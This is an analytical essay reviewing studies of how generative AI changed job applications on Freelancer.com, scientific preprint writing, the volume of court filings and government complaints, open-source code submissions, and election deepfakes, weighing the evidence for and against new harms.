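On Freelancer.com, employers advertise one-off tasks such as building a web page, and workers around the world reply with a price and a short cover letter. In April 2023 the company added a button that wrote a letter tailored to the job. Only workers on plans costing $8.95 a month or more could use it, and employers couldn't see who did.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) compared workers who had the button with workers who didn't, before and after the launch. If callbacks rose by three points among workers with the button and by two among the others, they would attribute the extra point to the tool. They assumed that without the tool, both groups would have changed by the same amount. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month before the launch, so they allowed for it to affect the groups differently, as long as that effect had stabilized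 by the launch.

Access to the button raised a worker's chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 0.43 percentage points. Most letters from these workers didn't use the tool. If access helped only the letters written with it, their chance of a callback rose by 3.56 points, a 51% increase over the usual rate of 7%. Cui and colleagues describe this estimate as statistically weak, and the advantage faded after two months although the letters stayed just as tailored. The estimate also overstates what workers gained as a group, because they compete for the same jobs. When a user wins a callback that would have gone to somebody without the tool, the comparison adds the other worker's loss to the user's gain.

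Tailoring also came to matter less across the whole market. Cui and colleagues measured it by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job advertisement. Before the launch, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored (roughly the typical gap between a letter and the average) was about 0.65 percentage points more likely to get a callback. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.32 points, a 51% fall that matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. The link between tailoring and job offers weakened by 79%.

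The economists measured these falls by comparing the market before and after, without an unaffected control group. GPT-4 may therefore have contributed, though the estimates barely changed when the economists accounted for its release. Which model caused the falls hardly matters to the dispute about generative AI.

### Why letters written by hand lost value too

Workers used the button for only 17% of letters, so it may seem odd that the link with callbacks halved. Cui and colleagues explain it with a version of Spence's signalling model in which employers can't tell which letters had help. An employer's best guess at a worker's ability is then:

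**expected ability = average + weight × (letter quality − average − AI's boost × chance that AI helped)**

The weight is the share of the variation in unassisted letters that reflects ability rather than luck. As an invented example, suppose the weight is one half, the average letter scores 50, and a worker writes a letter by hand that scores 70. Without AI, the employer estimates her ability at 60. Now suppose AI adds 20 points to a letter, and half of all letters that score 70 come from people who used it. The employer subtracts the average boost of 10 points before applying the weight, so the estimate of her ability drops to 55 even though she didn't use AI. Another worker, whose own letter would have scored 50, uses AI to score 70, and the estimate of his ability rises from 50 to 55.

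The data fit this account in one respect, since the tool helped weak writers most. The workers who had tailored their letters best beforehand improved 27% less than those who had tailored them worst. Few users added much of their own, and they sent more than three-quarters of the AI letters within a minute of generating them. Workers who spent longer editing won more offers, but Cui and colleagues caution that they may have edited most when a job suited them.

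### What a tailored proposal was worth

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, also studied Freelancer.com, using 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. Cui and colleagues note that the two teams began studying the question of AI independently. Their agreement gives more confidence in the findings about Freelancer.com but little evidence about other labour markets.

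Galdin and Silbert had one of Meta's language models grade proposals on nine questions, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Five covered tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post and understood the goal of the task. Four covered general quality, such as grammar and relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. The economists measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

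Employers could learn something even from that small effort. When the same worker spent longer on a proposal, it tended to be better tailored, and hired workers with better-tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Galdin and Silbert calculated how much a worker would have to cut a bid to gain the same advantage as from a better proposal. They made the same calculation for the website's reputation score, which depends mostly on past work.

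| Improvement of one standard deviation in | Worth before ChatGPT | Worth in March–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal | $26 | $15 |
| The reputation score | $28 | $46 |

Galdin and Silbert summarise this as employers valuing tailored proposals before language models but not after. That overstates their results, because the value fell to $15, or to $11 after they accounted for which proposals came from the website's AI tool, rather than to zero. Proposals had also become more varied, so the loss is larger for a fixed improvement, with one extra point on the scale having about a third of its earlier effect.

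Employers had good reason to pay less, because by 2024 a tailored proposal no longer predicted a five-star job. Effort still predicted one almost as strongly as before. Among hired workers, those who spent twice as long on the application were three to four percentage points more likely to get five stars. But employers can't see how long an applicant spent. They used to infer it from the proposal, but among proposals written with the AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time.

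Before ChatGPT, employers paid for signs that a worker had read the job post, but Galdin and Silbert couldn't detect that employers paid anything for general qualities, including clear grammar and a professional tone. These findings count against the objection that the change is welcome because employers had only been rewarding fluent English.

The number of applications per job also grew, from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 after, though AI may not be the only cause. Each application became less than half as likely to win the job. Employers seriously considered about 12 applicants per job before and 17 after, so many more people wrote proposals that employers never read.

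### A market without proposals

None of these records show whether worse workers got the jobs. To estimate that, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market before ChatGPT. Each worker chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. More able workers find that effort easier, so their proposals are better on average, and employers weigh the proposal against the price. After fitting the model to the real data, they removed the proposals from it and left workers to compete on price and the parts of their record that employers could see.

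In this simulation, where proposals carry no information at all, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody observed these changes in a real market. Employers on the real website still placed some value on tailored proposals in 2024, so the simulation probably overstates the damage up to then. Better AI models may since have brought the real market closer to the simulated one.

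The abler workers lose in the simulation partly because they tend to charge more. When employers can't tell who is abler, cheaper workers get more of the jobs. Employers can't rely on reputation instead, because the characteristics they can see, such as reputation and country, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Average pay falls by 5%, and workers as a group are 4% worse off even after counting the time they save on writing. Employers gain very slightly because they pay less, although the work they get is weaker. Together, workers and employers lose about 1%.

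"Ability" here is also only an estimate, which Galdin and Silbert inferred from each worker's bid and effort without testing anyone's coding. If some people put effort into proposals because they were short of work rather than skilled, the model would overstate their ability. But effort was linked to five-star ratings, which suggests that need wasn't the only reason for it.

In the real market, employers filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate, and workers completed them at nearly the same rate as before. Cui and colleagues likewise found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work. The market kept working despite AI, whose main effect may have been on who got the jobs.

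### When AI makes ability easier to see

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026), Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright show that AI can make applications more or less informative, depending on whether experts or novices gain more from it. Suppose a novice's pitch rates 2 out of 5 and an expert's rates 3. If AI adds a full point to the novice's rating and 0.2 to the expert's, the novice ends at 3 and the expert at 3.2, and an employer can barely tell them apart. If the expert gains the full point and the novice 0.2, the novice ends at 2.2 and the expert at 4, and the employer can tell them apart more easily than before.

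Cowgill and colleagues then ran an experiment in 2023 with 343 people who had experience in one field, such as data science or retail. Each wrote a pitch for a job or a business in that field and another in a field they didn't know, then revised both with ChatGPT. The 801 evaluators, who had experience in hiring or investing, judged how likely each writer was to have real experience. The evaluators knew which pitches had been revised with ChatGPT.

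Pitches improved and became more alike, and the evaluators' errors rose by 4–9% on measures of their uncertainty and percentage error. On the simplest measure, the average squared gap between their estimates and the truth, the change was too small to detect. The evaluators were also inaccurate to begin with. Their average squared error was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering "50%". The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much accuracy a real hiring process would lose.

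Among writers from countries where English isn't the main language, experts gained more from ChatGPT than novices did, and evaluators' percentage errors fell. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that novices with limited English struggle to question and correct ChatGPT's draft, while experts at least know their trade's vocabulary. The other measure of accuracy showed no clear difference between the two groups of writers, so this result is less certain than the general one.

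In a podcast episode with hosts Benzell and Fradkin, also called *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill accepted that the study is a proof of concept. He thinks weak applicants often gain most because strong ones are already near the top of what the task allows. A harder task might give good applicants room to pull ahead with AI's help. If so, an employer could recover some of the lost information by changing the assignment, without banning AI.

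Field experiments are less encouraging for applicants. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues ran two for *Labor market signals* (2026), accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in February. Language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't bring more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters care little about. AI also reduced grammatical errors, but its longer words made the letters harder to read. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more highly. In *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, an item in SUFE's university newsletter, Niccolò Zaccaria, one of the researchers, calls the results conservative because the letters came from the old ChatGPT 3.5.

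These results are more consistent with those from Freelancer.com than they first appear. Users there won more callbacks, but that advantage faded after two months, while the loss of information lasted. The tool also improved something different in each setting. On Freelancer.com it improved tailoring, which was exactly what employers had been paying for.

Help with writing can also be harmless. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which software that mainly corrected spelling and grammar got more jobseekers hired, and their employers were no less satisfied. The software, which wasn't generative AI, removed mistakes that may have kept employers from recognizing good workers, but applicants still had to show their interest in the job themselves.

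### Scientists write more papers

Scientific writing allows a much larger test. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online, usually before peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from three archives: arXiv, which covers fields including physics, mathematics and computer science; bioRxiv, for biology; and SSRN, for social science and law.

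To identify who was using AI, the researchers had a GPT-3.5 model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and recorded how its word choices differed from the originals. They then searched later abstracts for the same differences. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper in which these differences appeared, and compared that author's output before and after adoption with the output of similar authors whose papers never showed them.

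After adopting AI, researchers posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia, at 43% on arXiv and about 89% on both bioRxiv and SSRN. For researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 24% to 46%. Names are a crude guide to first language, but the pattern is consistent with AI mainly saving people the work of writing in English, which leaves them more time for research.

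More papers aren't a harm in themselves, and some of the other changes look like improvements. Adopters cited somewhat newer work and more books, and they didn't shift towards papers that were already famous.

### When complex prose became a bad sign

The evidence of harm is about what readers can infer from writing. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each abstract by sentence length and syllables per word. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among AI-assisted papers, whose prose was more complex on average, the relationship reversed, and the most complex were the least likely to be published.

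Publication by June 2024 is a rough measure of quality for papers from 2023 and early 2024, because many good ones were still waiting for a decision. So the researchers also examined the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores even for rejected papers. They found the same reversal there.

Complex prose had no merit in itself, but it used to accompany good work, perhaps because people who knew their subject well could write about it precisely. AI lets anyone write that way. Spence's theory requires only that the signal stop working, so it doesn't fully explain the reversal. One possible reason is that authors with weak results relied on AI more heavily or kept more of its wording. If so, AI made the weakness of their research harder to spot at a glance, without making the research itself worse.

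The rise in output is less certain than the precise percentages make it seem. The detector checks only abstracts, can't identify which co-author used AI, and misses people who edit AI text thoroughly. A scientist who is writing a lot also has more chances to post a paper that the detector flags, so some authors may seem to become more productive after adopting AI when they were already entering a busy period. Kusumegi and colleagues checked their results in many ways, but say they haven't shown cause and effect.

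The data also end before models could reason at length or carry out research themselves. Those models can change the science as well as the prose, so the figures cover an early stage, when AI was mostly a writing aid. Kusumegi and colleagues expect the later effects to be much larger.

### Winners, losers and self-interest

The clearest losers are people who used to stand out by making an effort. On Freelancer.com, these were workers who read the job post and wrote a proposal that responded to it. They lost part of their advantage whether or not they used AI. Newcomers are also at risk, because they have no record on the site to show employers. As employers shifted their attention from proposals to reputation, the share of applications from people who had never been hired there rose from 13% to 21%.

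Science may follow the same course. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose will rely more on an author's reputation and university. That would undo some of the gains from AI for researchers outside the English-speaking world, who are among those who have most clearly benefited so far. On Freelancer.com, those who have benefited include weaker writers and workers with long records of good reviews.

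Short trial contracts could let newcomers prove themselves. In Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Anaïs Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job, although a $100 task leaves little room for such a trial.

Self-interest can't explain why the results changed, though a defender of the amplification thesis can say that all this comes from that old human tendency. Applicants wanted jobs and scientists wanted publications just as much in 2021, when tailoring an application took some effort and applications were still informative.

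Some applicants were no doubt slightly dishonest, as the defender might reply, because they passed off a machine's attention to the job as their own. But the loss doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. Cowgill's evaluators knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with, and on average they thought writers no more likely to be experts when it had helped, but they still found it harder to tell which of those writers were experts.

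On the strict reading, then, existing human tendencies don't explain this harm. It is a real example of the new-harm thesis, though not yet a large one. Even in a simulated market where proposals are worthless, the combined loss is about 1%, and most of the harm is that good workers lose jobs to worse workers.

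## Records from courts, complaint offices and software projects: the load of cheap submissions

The law usually obliges courts and complaint offices to deal with whatever arrives, whereas an employer on Freelancer.com who receives 63 proposals can leave most of them unread. When AI leads people to send more documents, or longer ones, staff have more work and everyone else in the queue waits longer. These offices' records show much of that load but rarely whether the extra submissions deserved to succeed, which matters a great deal in judging how much of the burden is a harm.

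### Requests to government

Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases from 11 countries. The cases include freedom-of-information requests in Australia, objections to property valuations in the Netherlands, comments on Japan's energy plan and claims for disability benefit in Brazil. Government officials said AI was involved in 58 cases, and in the other 26 only outside sources such as news outlets said so. Most of the people behind the surges acted in good faith, but a few did not, such as Brazilians who claimed benefits with AI-generated medical certificates.

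Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 of the cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes in 42. People nearly always had a chatbot write the text and handled the rest of the process themselves. This may partly reflect what officials can notice. A clerk can recognise a chatbot's style in a long letter but not in a form full of tick boxes, so officials may be slower to attribute a rise in forms to AI.

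The size of the rises is much less clear, because only 25 of the cases include figures for volume. One of the most striking figures comes from German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits. Some of these courts saw their caseload grow by 55% in 2025 and attribute most of the growth to AI-generated claims. Some letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that any explanation other than AI would require officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. But the officials agree partly because the researchers kept only cases in which somebody had blamed AI. Officials also read the same news about chatbots, and those with a backlog may prefer to blame AI rather than a shortage of staff. Still, many of them had read the submissions, which makes their judgement more reliable than a guess based on rising totals.

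The strain so far is moderate. Staff are overworked and some services have asked for more money, but organised mass-comment campaigns caused more trouble in the past. In the worst cases, including the German courts, the Dutch valuations and civil claims in Britain and South Korea, a submission is worth money to the sender or forces the office to act, and the difficulty of writing one used to be the main limit on how many arrived.

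### Complaints about banks and councils

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit-reporting companies. *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) credits Schmitz with research showing that complaints had risen fivefold by September 2026. Chen attributes the rise to ordinary people who finally had the tools to complain, but doesn't give a starting year, so readers can't tell whether it began after ChatGPT's release or how fast it was. Complaints grew by about 50% a year if the rise took four years, and more than doubled each year if it took two.

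The increase in complaints has other plausible causes. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, which is mainly about lawsuits, reports that American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025 and that more lower-income borrowers were falling behind. By October 2025 the Bureau had also dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions and drastically cut its complaints programme. Customers may have more to complain about when lenders expect less punishment, and cuts to the programme would lengthen delays even if complaints hadn't increased. Companies that pursue claims for clients may also be filing complaints in bulk, as they did with templates long before chatbots. The fivefold figure is therefore much better evidence that the Bureau has more complaints to handle than that AI caused the increase.

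British councils and other public bodies describe a similar problem. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* reported in November 2026 that complaints had grown in number and length, that many public servants blamed chatbots, and that budgets had not grown to match. Some complaints rely on sources that are irrelevant or don't exist, which staff discover only by looking them up. These accounts come from people who do the work and include no figures for volume, so they don't show how large the increase is. They are consistent with two British cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, online money claims and consultations on local planning, where submissions became longer and more numerous.

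### People who sue without a lawyer

American federal courts keep much better records. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, roughly 11% involved somebody without a lawyer. In the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8%, or 41,490 cases, compared with an earlier average of 23,210. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides stayed roughly level, so most of the additional litigants without lawyers were probably not clients who had dropped theirs, but people new to the courts.

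The rise was concentrated in cases where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure. Patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise, barely increased. One would expect this pattern if chatbots were helping people write complaints.

Shah and Levy also counted docket entries, the court's log of every motion, order and hearing. For cases without a lawyer, the average number of entries in the first 180 days rose from 16.9 before ChatGPT to 23.3 in spring 2025. Because there were also more of these cases, their total entries per court rose by 158%. Cases with lawyers generated 23% more entries each, so lawyers seem to be filing more too. Yet cases took no longer to finish than before the pandemic.

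Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused any of this, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Georgetown Law still thinks they give AI too much weight as an explanation and neglect older reasons why people go to court without a lawyer. The records help to test each of its three objections.

The share of federal cases brought by people without lawyers may have begun rising in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. That earlier upturn may explain some of the later increase, but not its acceleration. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied about 2.8 million federal cases and found that people without lawyers brought 11.33% of them between late 2007 and ChatGPT's release, but 13.06% in the last four quarters of that period. The share then rose much faster, by about three percentage points a year, and reached 22.3% in the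 summer of 2025.

Almost all of the increase in people without lawyers came from plaintiffs, who rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while defendants without lawyers fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Georgetown Law also blames economic hardship, because people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer, but those people would be defendants. Hardship may also push people to sue a lender or an employer. If it were the main cause, though, a larger share of them would probably ask the court to waive its filing fee, and Cohen-Sasson found that this share fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

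The last objection is that people had to sue for themselves in 2025 because the Justice Department froze new civil rights litigation. This could well have contributed to that year's jump, but it can't explain the previous year's rise in Shah and Levy's figure, from 11.4% to 14.5%. AI probably explains much of the federal rise, although nobody can yet say how much.

### How much of the text AI wrote

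The documents themselves provide more direct evidence. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 federal complaints, including some by lawyers, through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019–2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that the published test of Pangram's accuracy didn't include legal writing. The 800 older complaints partly address this objection because they show that Pangram rarely mistakes human legal writing for AI writing, but they can't show how much AI writing it misses.

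The Stanford paper "Detection Objection" examines this problem in four state courts. State courts handle over 90% of American civil cases. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, the researchers' own summary, reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases, so it gives a detector less information.

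To calibrate their estimate, the researchers needed documents whose origin they knew. They used filings from the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of cases in which judges had criticised someone for citing invented authorities, a near-certain sign of AI. The researchers combined these filings with a set of controls to make a benchmark called PhantomDocket. They then used ScoreMix, their method for correcting a detector's output, to estimate what share of new filings look more like those with invented citations than like those written before ChatGPT.

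A simplified example with invented numbers shows why known documents help. Suppose a detector has a strict and a loose setting, and a third of new complaints are AI-written.

| Share that the detector flags | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Filings known to be AI-written | 50% | 90% |
| Filings from before ChatGPT | 5% | 30% |
| New filings | 20% | 50% |

The strict and loose settings give the same answer for new filings when compared with the results for known documents, although the raw results, 20% and 50%, seem to contradict each other. On the strict setting, 20% is a third of the way from 5% to 50%, and on the loose setting, 50% is a third of the way from 30% to 90%.

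With their calibrated method, the Stanford researchers found that the share of Santa Clara complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026, among those they examined. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar result for San Francisco and says the figures exclude debt-collection cases. The researchers call their estimates conservative, which is plausible because people who cite invented cases are careless users, and a thoroughly edited complaint would look less like theirs.

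But a person who would have sued anyway may now use a chatbot to do it, so a complaint written with AI isn't necessarily an additional one. In Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts says administrators don't know for certain whether AI is increasing the number of cases. Contract cases are rising while injury and property cases are not. Robinson suspects AI because she sees no economic explanation for the difference, though Georgetown Law would presumably point to household debt. She also notes that many contract cases come from debt collectors, who could be using AI themselves. A thousand new lawsuits from one collection agency and a thousand from individual tenants would look the same in a court's annual total.

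### Code that volunteers have to review

Anyone may propose a change to an open-source project's code, and a maintainer, often a volunteer, decides whether to accept it. The Linux Foundation, which supports many such projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that respondents estimated about a quarter of the proposed changes they receive are low-quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers there now worry more about burnout than about code quality.

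The survey is small, and its figures are estimates from memory, not counts. The category also includes both good changes written with AI and bad ones written by hand. The finding about burnout is more useful because maintainers are the best judges of their own exhaustion, but it doesn't show how much of that exhaustion is due to AI.

Respondents who use AI said that it roughly halves the time they spend writing code and cuts the time they spend reviewing it by more than 40%. If contributors kept working the same hours, they would send about twice as many changes, and each would take a reviewer at most 60% as long. Total reviewing time would rise by up to about 20%, even for reviewers who use AI as effectively as the contributors do. Three in four maintainers already use AI to help review submissions. The savings are smaller for harder work, and about one in five developers said AI slows them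 down on the most complex tasks.

Six in ten contributors said they check AI-written code line by line and test it fully before sending it, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. Those answers are hard to reconcile with the maintainers' complaints, unless contributors overstate how carefully they check or a few careless people who didn't answer the survey send a great deal. Either explanation fits the amplification thesis fairly well, because people were careless before AI and it gives careless people more to send. It also suggests that the load can fall. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, went from complaining about AI slop in 2025 to welcoming good AI-assisted security reports by April 2026.

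### Claims that friction used to keep out

Georgetown Law's most important criticism of Shah and Levy is of the word "burden". It objects to treating people without lawyers as the source of the courts' troubles when they are using the one form of help they can afford. On this view, much of the surge is unmet need that never used to reach the courts.

Shah and Levy's own figures give this argument some support. If easier drafting mainly attracted hopeless cases, outcomes should have worsened, but they hardly changed. Among cases without a lawyer that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. Outright wins stayed below 1%.

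The mix of outcomes stayed stable as the number of cases grew, so more people got something. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. For each additional settlement, judges dismissed roughly two and a half additional cases. A settlement doesn't prove a claim was valid, since a company may pay a small sum to avoid legal fees. Some dismissed cases may have been sound claims that a lawyer could have saved.

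Cohen-Sasson's results are less encouraging. The study scored complaints by people without lawyers for three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words common in AI text and a varied vocabulary. It then took the complaints filed after ChatGPT's release and compared the high-scoring ones with the rest. The comparison covers civil rights cases and a mix of cases under other statutes, but excludes complaints on standard court forms.

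| | Signs of AI | Few signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the data | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The complaints with signs of AI looked more professional but did worse. The difference in wins could easily be chance, because only 47 of the AI-flagged cases had a clear judgment, but the difference in dismissals is harder to attribute to chance. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may be giving people access to drafting rather than to justice. The large share of newcomers makes it less likely that a few habitual litigants are behind the surge. It might also explain part of the gap in dismissals, since beginners would probably do worse than experienced litigants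 with or without a chatbot.

For a plaintiff who would never have sued without AI, a 61% chance of dismissal may still be better than having no case at all, though it isn't better for the judge or for a defendant who did nothing wrong. But according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), a judge named Braswell and many colleagues find AI-assisted filings easier to rule on, even if there are more of them.

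Welfare benefits are an even clearer example of unmet entitlement. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its budgets on past claim numbers. If chatbots help more eligible people to claim, the department will overspend. The extra money would go to people to whom Parliament had already promised it, but the overspend will look like damage from AI. The German social courts may be a milder case. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI improves a claimant's chance of success there, but if that chance stays the same while claims rise by 55%, successful claims also rise by 55%.

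A court that receives few filings may still treat people unfairly. When someone sued for a debt doesn't respond, the court can grant the collector a default judgment, a win without a hearing. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 such judgments from Los Angeles and found that 4% should never have been granted, 10% were for too much money and 32% contained errors that needed correcting before judgment. If AI helped those defendants reply, the court would have more documents to read but would make fewer mistakes.

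### Success rates, staff time and delay

Three kinds of data would help separate valid claims from needless work: how often the additional claims succeed, how much staff time they take and how long they make other people wait. In an invented example, an office that used to receive 1,000 claims a year and approve 500 now receives 2,000, and each takes an hour to handle.

| | Mostly unmet entitlement | Mostly needless work |
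|---|---|---|
| Claims approved now | 1,000 | 550 |
| Overall success rate | 50% | 27.5% |
| Success rate of the additional claims | 50% | 5% |
| Extra staff hours per additional approval | 2 | 20 |

The office is equally busy in both columns, so its intake records would look identical. Spending two hours to correct one person's benefits is the office's job. Twenty hours is hard to justify if the sums are small, though it might be well worth it if the claim concerned somebody's home. The overall success rate understates the problem in the second column because it includes the original 1,000 claims as well as the new ones.

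Success rates can also mislead if an office dismisses claims in batches, because the rate would be low whatever the claims' merit. Schmitz and colleagues report that some German and Japanese authorities dismissed consultation responses this way. To assess the claims' merit, an independent reviewer would have to judge a random sample of old and new claims without knowing what the office had decided, much as Worledge and colleagues did for default judgments.

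Hardly any of these records include staff time. Docket entries are only a rough substitute, because an entry can be a one-line notice or a 60-page motion. Time per case also depends on the tools staff have. In Worledge and colleagues' tests, an AI assistant that cited its sources saved reviewers up to 34% of their time on checks that required searching through many documents, and reduced their errors by up to 62%. Shah and Levy note that current guidance forbids federal judges to use AI for drafting opinions, so courts can't take full advantage of the technology litigants are using.

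How much the other people in the queue lose depends on how long they wait. If the office in the example has enough staff for 1,500 claims a year, 500 will be waiting at the end of the first year, and someone who applies then will wait four months. A year later, with the same intake and staff, the wait will be eight months. In the second column, most of that delay comes from claims that should have failed, and it holds up people with good claims. The federal courts had avoided longer delays up to 2025, but their judges were handling nearly twice as many cases without lawyers as before, and only Congress can add more judges.

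## Counts of deliberate misuse: elections, spam and fraud

Unlike a court, which has to read what people send it, a voter can scroll past a fake video, and most people delete spam. Deception can therefore grow enormously in volume without doing much more harm. The available counts are also weak because most record how often deceivers use AI, and few compare the result with what the same people would have done without it.

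### AI in the 2024 elections

The best-known count on the "people" side of the dispute is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published in December 2024. They examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. For instance, Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retribution, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his voice to read out what he typed.

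For each of the other 39 cases, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. It was never more than a few hundred dollars. Before the New Hampshire primary, voters received a recorded call in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote. An impersonator could have recorded it about as easily. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

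Many election fakes are cheap fakes, meaning misleading media made without AI, by ordinary editing, staging or relabelling. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes in the misinformation it documented about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh, the ratio was more than 20 to one.

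The American ratio implies that AI increased the number of known fakes by at most about a seventh, assuming nobody would have made any of the AI fakes by other means. If people would have made all of them anyway, AI added nothing. The cost estimates suggest that the true increase is closer to zero, but they show only that people could have made the fakes without AI, not that they would have.

### Demand and distribution

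Kapoor and Narayanan argue that distribution, not the supply of false material, has always limited misinformation. AI makes a fake cheaper to produce but doesn't make anyone see it. People look for stories that fit what they already believe, so a lie about a politician mostly reaches those who already dislike that politician. If one of them reads ten false posts a day, they would still read about ten if AI raised the number available from 1,000 to 10,000.

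This argument applies to readers who choose what to look at. According to the essay, it applies best to close races between well-matched parties, where voters already get as much misinformation as they want. Narayanan's collection of evidence on overwhelmed institutions doesn't contradict it, because a complaints office, for example, can't choose to read only some of the letters it receives.

Kapoor and Narayanan also limit their argument to political misinformation, so their essay doesn't show that AI deception in general is harmless. They accept that AI poses real dangers through sexual images made without consent, child abuse material and the "liar's dividend", the chance for powerful people to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. They exempt financial scams too, because a more realistic video may well fool more victims. Four of the 78 cases were scams, and 35 of the other 74 were deceptive.

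### What the 78 cases leave out

A database of known fakes leaves out any that nobody recognised. The essay acknowledges that entries may be missing, but cites as some reassurance a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which had 133. That list began earlier, in September 2023, and it also includes only fakes that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many were missed.

Some of the 39 cases without deceptive intent were still harmful, such as chatbots that gave voters wrong answers about elections. A voter who misses a deadline because a chatbot gave the wrong date loses their vote, just as they would if someone had deliberately deceived them. Kapoor and Narayanan had good reason to separate these cases from propaganda, but such errors are the kind of harm that the new-harm thesis is about, and the headline figure includes them among the reassuring cases.

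The cost of making one fake is also a poor guide to how many fakes people will make. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in a rural district of Bangladesh who used Claude to produce at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines supporting the Awami League, a party then out of power. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". If each story had cost only $20 to write by hand, the 300 would have cost $6,000, a small sum for a political party but a large one for most individuals.

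Finally, the cases date from 2024, and video generators have improved greatly since then. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that better tools wouldn't make much difference, because the tools don't change what voters want to believe, but cases from 2024 can't show whether that prediction is right.

### What campaign workers used AI for

People who work on campaigns can describe uses of generative AI that never reach a database. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there. In both places the interviewees were people who fight disinformation, such as fact-checkers and journalists, and in India they also included influencers and consultants who make political material. The fact-checkers had expected hidden, hostile fakes, but most of the uses people described were of other kinds.

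| | Viewers can tell it is AI | Viewers can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes a politician | A cloned voice singing a song | A speech dubbed into another language with the candidate's permission |
| Attacks a politician | Opponents' faces in a comic film scene | A speech altered to add something controversial |

Only the bottom right-hand cell matches the usual idea of a deepfake. An Indian consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, said that his team had deliberately made one image look like a cartoon. Viewers knew it wasn't real, but it still got the message across.

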